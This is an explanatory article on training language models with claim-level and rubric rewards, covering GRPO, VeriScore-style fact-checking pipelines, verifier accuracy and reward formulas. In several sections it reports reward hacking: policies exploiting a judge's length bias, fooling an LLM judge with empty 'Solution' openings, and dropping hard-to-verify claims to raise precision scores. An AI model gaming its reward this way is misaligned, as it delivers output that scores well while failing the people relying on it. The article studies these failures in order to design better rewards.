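# Training language models with claim-by-claim and rubric rewards

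## Why a long answer is scored in parts

Claim-by-claim and rubric rewards are methods for training language models on tasks that have no answer key. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. Developers first train it to predict existing text. Later, they have the model answer questions, a program or another model scores its answers, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A program can score an arithmetic answer by comparing the final number with the right one, but a biography, a reply to a worried patient or a written proof has no single correct text to compare it with. Claim-by-claim and rubric methods instead split the output into small parts, judge each part, and combine the judgments into one score, called a *decomposed reward*.

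### Learning from scores

This kind of training is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is the *policy*, and the number it gets for an answer is the *reward*. Nobody has to show the policy a good answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, describes the principle as checking the destination and skipping the path. The policy makes its own attempts, and training pushes it toward the ones that ended well.

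The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward counts only in comparison with the rest of the group. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network about as large as the policy to predict what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computing. The comparison gives each answer an *advantage*:

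advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography, the policy writes four versions, and each version's reward is the share of its factual claims that a checker finds support for.

| Biography | Supported claims | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
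| C | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.25. Training now pushes the policy strongly toward A and away from D, and nudges it toward B and away from C. B gains even though four of its ten claims lack support, because it beat the average of a weak group. Note also that every token of an answer shares the same advantage, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) spells out for the standard setup. The one bad claim in A therefore becomes more likely along with the nine good ones. The policy learns to drop it only if, over many prompts, claims of that sort turn up more often in below-average answers. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried a version with a reward for each reasoning step, which lets different tokens in one answer carry different advantages.)

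If all four biographies had scored 0.55, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. A pass-or-fail reward on a hard task produces many groups in which every answer fails, which is a practical reason to give partial credit. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) concludes that a rubric reward should keep partial credit and vary whenever the answers differ in quality.

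GRPO usually includes a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model it started from. This helps keep the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token, the penalty is (*r* − ln *r* − 1) times a small coefficient, where *r* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Before multiplying by the coefficient, it is about 0.19 if training has doubled a token's probability and about 1.40 if training has multiplied it by ten.

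Papers differ on how strong to make the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) got better results late in training without the penalty.

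### Where one check is enough

The *DeepSeek-R1* project is the standard example of what simple rewards can do. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known result. For programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The reward did not depend on the reasoning. On AIME 2024, a high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

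The recipe works only when answers are short or a program can run them. Some researchers have replaced the matching rule with a model, so that "one half" counts as a match for "0.5", but *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that even those experiments used answers of about ten words.

Two good biographies of the same person may not share a sentence, so scoring a biography by comparing strings doesn't work. Judging the whole text true or false doesn't work either, because it is nearly always only partly true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break biographies written by ChatGPT into pieces of information and check each piece against Wikipedia. An average biography held about 35 pieces, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Even within single sentences, 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. A strict true-or-false verdict would give zero both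 to a text with a tenth of its facts right and to one with two-thirds right, so a policy trained on that verdict would get no credit for improving from a tenth to two-thirds.

A medical answer can also be bad even if everything in it is true. For example, a reply about chest pain may describe the heart correctly but fail to send the patient to hospital. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the grading criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench test. The 48,562 distinct criteria cover completeness, communication and attention to context as well as clinical accuracy.

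A proof problem either has no final answer or has one that doesn't show whether the proof is valid. "Show that there are infinitely many primes" has no numerical answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when a problem does have one, a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors. They found that models trained to get final answers right still often write invalid proofs and often declare invalid proofs correct.

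### What one overall score misses

The obvious alternative is to have a second model read the whole answer and give it a single score. This can be an ordinary language model with grading instructions (a *judge*) or a reward model that has learned from human preferences. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same small model with different rewards and then had a judge compare its conversational answers with those of a fixed competitor. After correction for length, the judge preferred the small model's answers 4.3% of the time before training, 29.9% after training on mathematics with an answer-checking rule, and 61.2% after training on chat prompts with a single-score reward model. So a single score can teach a model a lot about open-ended writing. But the evaluation also used overall preference, which doesn't show whether the facts were right.

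In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) reject a plain language-model judge as the reward for long factual answers. They argue that even the best models assess such answers unreliably because the models are themselves prone to hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods.

Another weakness is that the judge may not be told what a good answer needs. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations, using a judge that marked each answer from 1 to 10. The model scored 23.9% on held-out HealthBench conversations. When the judge also had a checklist written for each prompt, the trained model scored 35.9%. Some of that gain came from the expert answers used to write the checklists. With checklists written without those answers, the model scored 32.0%. The judge still returned a single mark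 in all these runs, so the experiment supports spelling out what a good answer needs but provides little evidence on whether to judge the items one at a time.

The most serious concern with an overall score is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Suppose a judge slightly favors length and gives 7 to the longer of two equally good replies and 6 to the shorter. GRPO trains on such differences, so each update pushes the policy toward length, until it writes essays that are no more helpful than the short replies were. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as training that raises the bias term instead of the quality term.

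Guo and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final training stage. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, saw a cruder failure, in which a policy collapsed into writing stock openings such as "Solution" with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting them.

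### Three ways to split an answer

Suppose someone asks who proved that there are infinitely many primes, and how. The model replies:

> Euclid proved in the *Elements*, around 300 BC, that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose there were only finitely many, and we listed them all. If we multiplied them together and added 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list would leave remainder 1. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list must be missing a prime.

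A checker can take this reply apart into atomic claims, rubric criteria or proof steps.

| Part | In this example | What the checker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim | Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is in the *Elements*. The *Elements* dates from around 300 BC. | Does the evidence support the claim? |
| Rubric criterion | Names Euclid. Explains why the new number has a prime factor outside the list. Contains the error that the new number must itself be prime (minus points). | Does the answer meet the criterion? |
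| Proof step | Assume a finite list of primes. Form the product plus 1. No listed prime divides it. Some prime does, so the list was incomplete. | Does the step follow from what came before? |

An *atomic claim* is a short statement that gives one piece of factual information. It must make sense on its own so that a checker can look it up without the rest of the answer.

A *rubric criterion* is one item on a list written for the prompt. Unlike the claims and the steps, it exists before the answer does, so a grader can use it to detect what an answer leaves out. The bare reply "Euclid proved it" would pass a claim check while containing no proof. Criteria can also describe faults. The HealthBench grader, whose instructions *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, takes one criterion per call. Some criteria carry negative points, and a good answer does not meet those. Gunjal and colleagues note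 that exact matching can be treated as a rubric with a single criterion. (The error in the table is a common one. The product of the primes up to 13, plus 1, is 30,031, which is 59 times 509 and so is not prime.)

A *proof step* cannot be judged alone. For example, a reader can't check "No listed prime divides it" without knowing what "it" is. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore gives the verifying model the problem and the surrounding steps along with the step being checked, and requires it to fail a step for errors such as circular reasoning. Order also matters, because a mistake can invalidate the steps that depend on it. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) check a solution's key claims in sequence and stop at the first error, although they use the verdict to repair the solution, not as a training reward.

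Splitting the score into parts makes each question narrower, which leaves less room for a judge's general tastes. The total can still be hacked. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. The model is useless, even though its replies contain many claims and all of them are correct.

### A slow checker and a fast model

All this checking takes a lot of computation. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers for each prompt and wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items, so judging every item separately takes 112 to 320 verdicts before a prompt can contribute to an update. Checking claims takes even more computation, since the checker must also search for evidence. Chen and colleagues started from a claim-checking program that needed two minutes per answer, and had to run its steps in parallel to bring that under five seconds before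 they could train with it.

The checker splits, searches and judges during training, so using the trained model requires none of this work. The lasting result is a changed set of probabilities in the policy, which can then run as an *end-to-end model*, meaning that it produces its reasoning and answer in one continuous pass, without handing subtasks to separate calls. Decomposed rewards therefore differ from systems that check or repair each answer before showing it to the user. They are also related to factored evaluation, an older proposal for judging a model's output through smaller questions that separate judges can answer.

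Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on scores from a proof-checking model, and also trained it to criticise its own proofs. The model can write a proof in one go, but it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, using a search that began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 checks of each.

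## How an answer is split into claims and checked

The checker behind a claim-level reward is usually a chain of language-model calls and web searches. A *claim extractor* splits the answer into atomic claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and drops anything that cannot be checked. A search program then looks for evidence, and a *verifier* (another language model) judges whether the evidence supports each claim.

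### One paragraph through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie, and the policy writes:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and moved to Paris in 1891. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She liked to walk through the Luxembourg Gardens on her way to lectures. Few lives in science are as inspiring as hers.

The extractor has to replace "she" with a name, because a search for "she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" could bring up the wrong person. It also drops the last sentence, which is an opinion, leaving five claims.

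| Claim after rewriting | What a search might find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Several biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. | Several biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | The prize's own website agrees | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. | The year was 1911 | Contradicted |
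| Marie Curie liked to walk through the Luxembourg Gardens on her way to lectures. | Nothing either way | Undetermined |

Three of the five claims have support, so the factual precision is 60% and the claim-level hallucination rate is 40%. The claim about the walk in the gardens counts against the answer as much as the wrong date does, although the walk may well have happened.

The same text from the policy can also score differently depending on how the extractor splits it and what it counts as a claim. If the extractor lists Curie's birthplace and birth year as separate claims, precision rises to four out of six, or 67%. If it counts the remark about inspiring lives as a claim and the verifier finds no support for it, precision falls to three out of six, or 50%.

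Some sentences do not divide cleanly into claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the title and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other. Such claims are common outside biographies. In a sample of answers to general questions, the extracted claims averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies.

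The verifier needs the evidence because its memory is unreliable. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from biographies it had written, without looking anything up, it accepted 90% of them, while human checkers had found support for 58%. When given passages from Wikipedia, it accepted 65%. Memory can still affect a model's judgments when it has the evidence. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested a model that scores summaries against a source document, using an existing dataset in which some documents had been altered to contradict well-known facts. With the altered documents, the model gave the higher score to a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the document about 3% of the time. With unaltered documents, it gave the unsupported summary the higher score only 0.2% of the time.

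### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring in 2023 as FActScore, which they built for biographies. It checks whether a chosen source supports each claim, not whether the claim is true in general. Their definition assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, though equal weighting means that a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong birthplace.

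Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. One model split the text into claims, a retriever fetched Wikipedia passages, and another model judged each claim true or false. For each of the three systems they studied, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human average, even though many of its verdicts on individual claims were wrong. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but the smaller model often gave the more accurate average because its wrong "true" verdicts offset its wrong "false" ones. That is fine for ranking systems over hundreds of biographies, but a reward has to score one answer at a time, and mistakes are much less likely to cancel out over a few dozen claims.

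FActScore did not resolve pronouns. One of its extracted claims is "His notable film credits include The Game", which is hard to check without knowing whose biography it came from. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), added a step that rewrites vague references and another that discards irrelevant claims. It also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check answers on almost any topic. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE's original setup as GPT-3.5 with a commercial interface to Google.

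Song and colleagues found that SAFE still extracted nearly everything. Its claims included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping statements about one museum, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Such statements are easy to support and can far outnumber the claims that matter. They also found that the relevance check sometimes discarded checkable claims.

VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*, each of which describes one event or state and includes the dates, places and other details needed to identify it. This leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. The extractor processes one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. VeriScore also extracted far more claims from biographies, at about two per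 sentence, than from short stories, at 0.03 per sentence.

VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the verifier up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against such results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and left the other 42% undetermined. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the undetermined claims into one "unsupported" category.

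When a paper reports a hallucination rate from VeriScore, most of the claims it counts as hallucinations may be ones for which a quick search found no support. One rejected claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Song and colleagues searched extensively and could neither confirm nor refute it.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

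### What the checking costs

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that an average answer in their data had 14 sentences and 23 verifiable claims. Scoring it with VeriScore therefore took 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier, or about 100 seconds in all. Checking was also expensive at first. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to check 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, before they trained small open models to do the same job.

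These delays are tolerable in a one-off evaluation but not in training. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, had about 4,000 training prompts and sampled four answers to each. At two minutes per answer, checking all 16,000 one after another would take 22 days. Their parallel version follows the same steps as VeriScore but takes under five seconds per answer. It sends all the sentences to the extractor in one batch, runs the searches concurrently, and then sends all the claims to the verifier in another batch.

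The speed came from hardware as well as better scheduling. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, extracted and verified the claims on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. Training the policy took another 40 H100s, 32 for updating it and 8 for generating text. The policy had 8 billion parameters, so the model checking its answers was almost nine times as large.

Rajendhran and colleagues instead tried to save computation by training an 8-billion-parameter model to read the whole answer along with the search results and list the claims and verdicts in a single pass. They report a 6.6-fold speedup, although the average times they list, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for their model, work out to 4.5-fold. The model's scores correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's, but the two agreed less closely on individual claims. The model reproduced 66% of VeriScore's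 claims with the same verdict, gave another 18% a different verdict and missed 15%. The researchers consider it still too slow for use during reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's graders for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two graders, both used for evaluation. For public test prompts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 first lists the factual claims in an answer that are relevant to the prompt. Each claim must be a self-contained sentence, and repeated claims appear only once. The grader then groups the claims into batches of ten. For each batch, another instance of o3 receives the original prompt and answer, searches the web up to three times per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

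This differs from VeriScore in three useful ways. The verifier can open pages and follow up on what it finds, whereas VeriScore's verifier gets only search snippets. The "unsure" label separates claims that lack evidence from claims that the evidence contradicts. The verifier also gets the whole answer, so it can catch the extractor's mistakes. Under OpenAI's instructions, a false claim counts as an error only if the evidence also contradicts the answer itself.

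An example from Rajendhran and colleagues shows why that rule matters. An answer listed the difficulties of crossing a rainforest, including unpredictable weather that can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms and rejected it, so the policy would have lost reward for a claim it never made.

OpenAI's other grader looked for major and minor errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People who independently assessed the claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to have correctly spotted an error. This is encouraging, although OpenAI was checking its own grader.

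By this measure, 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 made 7.2 correct claims per answer and o3 made 7.7, so GPT-5 did not get its lower error rate by saying much less.

OpenAI tested the later GPT-5.5 for hallucination on real conversations that users had flagged, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* (2026). According to Karo Zieminski's newsletter, single claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but the chance of an error somewhere in the answer fell by only 3%, because the answers contained more claims. Longer answers can offset a gain in accuracy per claim. For example, if each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of ten-claim answers contain an error. If that chance falls to 4% but answers grow to 13 claims,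 about 41% contain an error.

### How often the verdicts are right

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether published training gains reproduce, but it also includes the most detailed recent audit of VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from an untrained model and five trained ones. They saw the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts.

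VeriScore agreed with two human annotators on 84% of the 203 claims where they gave the same label about support. This figure can't be taken as its accuracy on ordinary output, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and left out those on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims they both labelled, so part of the difficulty lies in the task.

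Annotators confirmed VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of the claims it rejected, even though they counted undetermined claims as unsupported. The search results therefore did support about a third of the rejected claims.

That could change a score a great deal. VeriScore gave the untrained model's biographies a precision of 35%, but if the audit's rates held for all of those claims, the true figure would be about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This correction is rough because the sample had an unusually large share of irrelevant claims. Its direction still agrees with Amatya and colleagues, who conclude that VeriScore, if anything, underestimates precision.

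Extraction was also unreliable. When Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same answers, the extractor produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 audited claims were not claims. In one biography of a singer, the extractor listed bare song titles as claims, and the verifier marked them as supported.

Changing the evidence moved the scores even more. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web. The untrained model's precision dropped from 35% to 14%, and the ranking of the trained models changed. The articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web results had supported. A true detail from a newspaper interview, for example, fails this check if it isn't in the article.

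An earlier test seems to show the opposite. In *FactAlign* (2024), Huang and Chen replaced SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia retriever and reported very little effect. Their counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. But the correlation for supported claims would stay high even if every answer lost the same large share of them. Amatya and colleagues also limited the search to one article per person, which is much more restrictive than searching all of Wikipedia. Wikipedia may therefore be adequate for comparing some models, but precision figures based on different sources are not comparable.

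### When a wrong verdict becomes a reward

An error that affects all answers equally does little harm to training. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of the claims it should accept and 5% of those it should reject. An answer with nine good claims out of ten then scores 0.725 on average, and an answer with five out of ten scores 0.425. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.3, but the better answer still scores higher. GRPO also largely undoes the shrinkage when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

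Some kinds of true claims are probably wrongly rejected more often than others. The claims that Song and colleagues saw rejected tended to be obscure, to connect two facts, or to need evidence from many documents. For example, one biography of a minor composer might contain five facts that any search will confirm, while another contains the same five plus five true facts from parish records that are not online. The first would score 1.0 and the second 0.5, so training would push the policy toward the first. Over many prompts, the policy learns to favor facts that are easy to find on the web and to leave out the rest, including some it could have stated correctly.

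Some of that caution is worth having. Min and colleagues found that the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, so a model's obscure claims deserve suspicion (although Wikipedia also has less information about obscure people). However, a reward that merges "contradicted" with "undetermined" can't teach the policy which obscure claims to trust, because it penalizes an invented detail and a true but undocumented one equally.

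Random errors cause a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify them. Suppose four equally good biographies score 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.56 because of small differences in extraction. The standard deviation is so small that the lowest and highest get advantages of −1.4 and +1.4, the same as if one had been terrible and the other excellent. This noise should average out over many prompts, but it wastes training. Chen and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small.

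In the audit, only 3% of the accepted claims should have been rejected, but that rate could rise if a policy is trained for longer against the same verifier. If the verifier reliably passes some type of false claim, answers containing it will score well and the policy will produce more of them.

As a partial precaution, Chen and colleagues trained against their Llama-based checker and tested with the original VeriScore models. A policy that had only learned the quirks of one checker should score worse with the other. But both versions extract the same kind of claim and search for evidence through Google, so a policy that had learned to avoid hard-to-find facts would score well with both.

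## From claim verdicts to a single reward

Once the verifier has labelled every claim, a formula turns the labels into a single reward. Most formulas need only the total number of claims in the answer (*T*) and the number of supported claims (*F*). They usually treat undetermined claims as unsupported, and they give every claim the same weight, whereas rubrics often weight some items more than others. The choice of formula determines which claims increase the policy's reward.

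### The main formulas

The simplest reward is factual precision, *F*/*T*. As *FactAlign* points out, a model can exploit it by making only the one claim it is surest of.

Chen and colleagues use *F*/(*T* + 1), which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues note that the added 1 also makes the answer with more claims score higher when two answers have the same precision. An answer whose claims are all supported scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with forty. The formula therefore discourages one-line answers but barely distinguishes a long answer from a very long one.

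F1@*K*, which Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE, sets a target for quantity. An answer needs *K* supported claims for full recall, so recall *R* is *F*/*K*, capped at 1. The score combines recall with precision *P*:

F1@*K* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

This average, the harmonic mean, stays low if either part is low. With *K* = 20, an answer consisting of one supported claim has perfect precision but scores only 0.095.

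Someone has to choose *K*. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that models made in each domain, while *FactAlign* used 100. Chen and colleagues consider such a constant partly arbitrary, because it does not reflect how many facts a good answer could contain. (They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the cap in Song and colleagues' formula prevents that.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, replace *K* with a list of facts for each prompt. They sample eight answers to the prompt from the starting model, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. Recall is the share of the list that a new answer states correctly, so true facts that aren't on the list don't increase it. The list can't include any fact, however important, that the starting model didn't mention in those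 eight answers.

A penalty rule gives one point for each supported claim and deducts *c* points for each unsupported one:

*F* − *c*(*T* − *F*)

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a reward of this kind, *F* − 0.6*T*. Each supported claim adds 0.4 and each unsupported claim subtracts 0.6, which is the penalty rule with *c* = 1.5 on a smaller scale. They note that without the 0.6 deduction per claim, the policy could raise its reward by producing many claims, including many wrong ones.

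Chen and colleagues' full reward has three terms:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail, although the logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before. The third term is needed because the claim counts include true claims in full even when they are irrelevant to the question. To compute this term, the starting model writes its own answer, then judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. Outputs in the wrong format get a reward of −1 instead.

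Chen and colleagues set *λ* to 0 and *μ* to 0.1 for their main model. If an answer has eight supported claims out of ten, winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, slightly more than the 0.09 added by replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one.

### When one more claim pays

Suppose the policy could add a claim that has probability *p* of being true, and that the verifier makes no mistakes. Under *F*/(*T* + 1), the expected reward after the addition is (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2). Adding the claim pays when

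(*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2) > *F*/(*T* + 1)

Multiplying out gives *p*(*T* + 1) > *F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*T* + 1)

The right-hand side is the answer's current reward. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten has a reward of 8/11, or 0.727. Adding a claim with a 90% chance of being true raises the expected reward to 8.9/12, or 0.742. Adding one with a 60% chance lowers it to 8.6/12, or 0.717, even though the claim is more likely true than false. The same derivation for plain precision gives a break-even probability of *F*/*T*, which is 0.8 here.

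Under the penalty rule, the extra claim changes the expected reward by *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

This threshold does not depend on the rest of the answer. It is 50% for *c* = 1, 60% for *c* = 1.5 and 90% for *c* = 9.

F1@*K* has one threshold below the target and another above it. While *F* is less than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*F*/(*T* + *K*), and a claim pays when *p* exceeds *F*/(*T* + *K*). That fraction is always below one half, because *F* is no larger than *T* and is smaller than *K*. An answer short of its target therefore gains from any claim that is at least as likely true as false, and often from worse ones. Once *F* reaches *K*, recall can't rise any further, and the threshold jumps to about the answer's own precision. (The exact value is *F*(*F* + *T* + 2) ÷ [(*F* + *T*)(*T* + 1)].)

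The table shows the expected reward for the same answer, with eight supported claims out of ten, under each formula.

| Formula | Reward now | After adding a 90% claim | After adding a 60% claim | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F*/*T* | 0.800 | 0.809 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| *F*/(*T* + 1) | 0.727 | 0.742 | 0.717 | 0.727 |
| *F*/(*T* + 1) + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) | 0.947 | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.646 |
| F1@*K*, *K* = 20 | 0.533 | 0.574 | 0.555 | 0.267 |
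| F1@*K*, *K* = 8 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.808 |
| *F* − 1.5(*T* − *F*) | 5.00 | 5.75 | 5.00 | 0.600 |

*FactAlign*'s results fit the prediction for F1@*K*. For training, it labelled an answer as good if the answer's F1@100 was above 0.75, which takes at least 71 supported claims at 80% precision. The average answer from its smallest model grew from 67 claims to 135, while precision rose only from 77% to 80%. The longer answers therefore had about 108 supported claims, just past the target of 100. The formula may not be the only cause, since the training data also included general preference data, which tends to lengthen answers too.

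In practice, *p* is the chance that the verifier marks the claim as supported, so *p* may fall below the threshold for a true claim that is hard to find online.

### Easy claims in, hard claims out

Over many prompts, training should push the policy toward claims above these thresholds and away from claims below them, even though the policy does not calculate the thresholds.

Under a ratio, removing a claim raises the expected reward exactly when adding that claim would lower it. If one of the ten claims in the example has a 60% chance of being true, deleting it raises the expected reward from 0.727 to 0.740. Adding a claim with a 90% chance of being true would raise the reward only slightly more, and the policy can do both.

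Suppose a user asks why a bridge collapsed. The cause is the hardest part to get right, while the bridge's location, length and opening year are easy. If the reward is the fraction of claims that are correct, the policy can raise it by leaving out the cause and adding the name of the river, even though the answer then no longer explains the collapse.

A ratio's threshold for adding a claim also depends on the rest of the answer. If an answer about a famous person has a reward of 0.95, adding a claim with a 90% chance of being true lowers the reward on average. If an answer about an obscure person has a reward of 0.30, adding a claim with only a 40% chance of being true raises it. Readers would probably want the reverse, since errors about obscure people are harder to notice. The threshold also rises during training as the policy becomes more accurate, so a claim that would raise the reward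 at the start can lower it later.

The penalty rule avoids this by applying the same standard to every answer. *Only Say What You Know* uses the same argument to justify marking the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. If including a correct step gains *u*₁, including a wrong one loses *u*₂, and leaving a step out gains and loses nothing, the best policy includes a step when its chance of being correct exceeds *u*₂/(*u*₁ + *u*₂). Setting *u*₁ to 1 and *u*₂ to *c* gives the threshold derived above.

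However, the reward under the penalty rule has no upper limit. With *c* = 1.5, every claim with a 90% chance of being true adds 0.75 to the expected reward, however many claims the response already contains. Under *F*/(*T* + 1), the total can never reach 1. The penalty rule therefore discourages hard claims less but gives the policy a stronger incentive to add easy ones.

Liu and Wang check relevance before applying their formula, and give −1 to any output that fails that check or breaks their other requirements. A well-formed answer with two supported claims and eight unsupported ones gets −4, so the policy would score better by breaking the format.

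Of the per-claim deductions tested, 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and coverage. A deduction of 1.0 made the policy too cautious because a supported claim then added nothing to the reward and an unsupported one subtracted a point, so no claim could raise the expected reward.

All of these rules give partial credit. An all-or-nothing reward, by contrast, gives an answer nothing if the checker finds even one error.

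### One score for the answer or credit for each part

The checker produces a verdict for every claim, but ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update contains no information about which claims were wrong.

The four biographies in the earlier GRPO example had 9, 6, 5 and 2 supported claims out of 10. The unsupported claim in the best biography had an advantage of +1.4, and the two supported claims in the worst had −1.4. If training instead compares all 40 claims with one another, the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Every supported claim then gets +0.9 and every unsupported one −1.1, whichever biography it appears in.

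In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) make this change sentence by sentence. Their models answer questions from supplied passages, and the usual reward is the share of sentences that the passages support. The researchers also withhold credit from sentences that the model copied from the passages or that add nothing to the question.

To isolate the effect of comparing sentences, they trained one model with the same sentence scores but gave each whole answer a single advantage. The sentences this model wrote itself had a higher error rate on four of the five test sets. On ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for explanations, the rate was 5.1% instead of 3.4%. But the model also wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own, 3.3 per answer instead of 3.0.

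Assigning credit more precisely does not help if the reward encourages the wrong behavior. When Pham and colleagues kept the comparison between sentences but rewarded any supported sentence, all four models copied more from the passages than they had before training.

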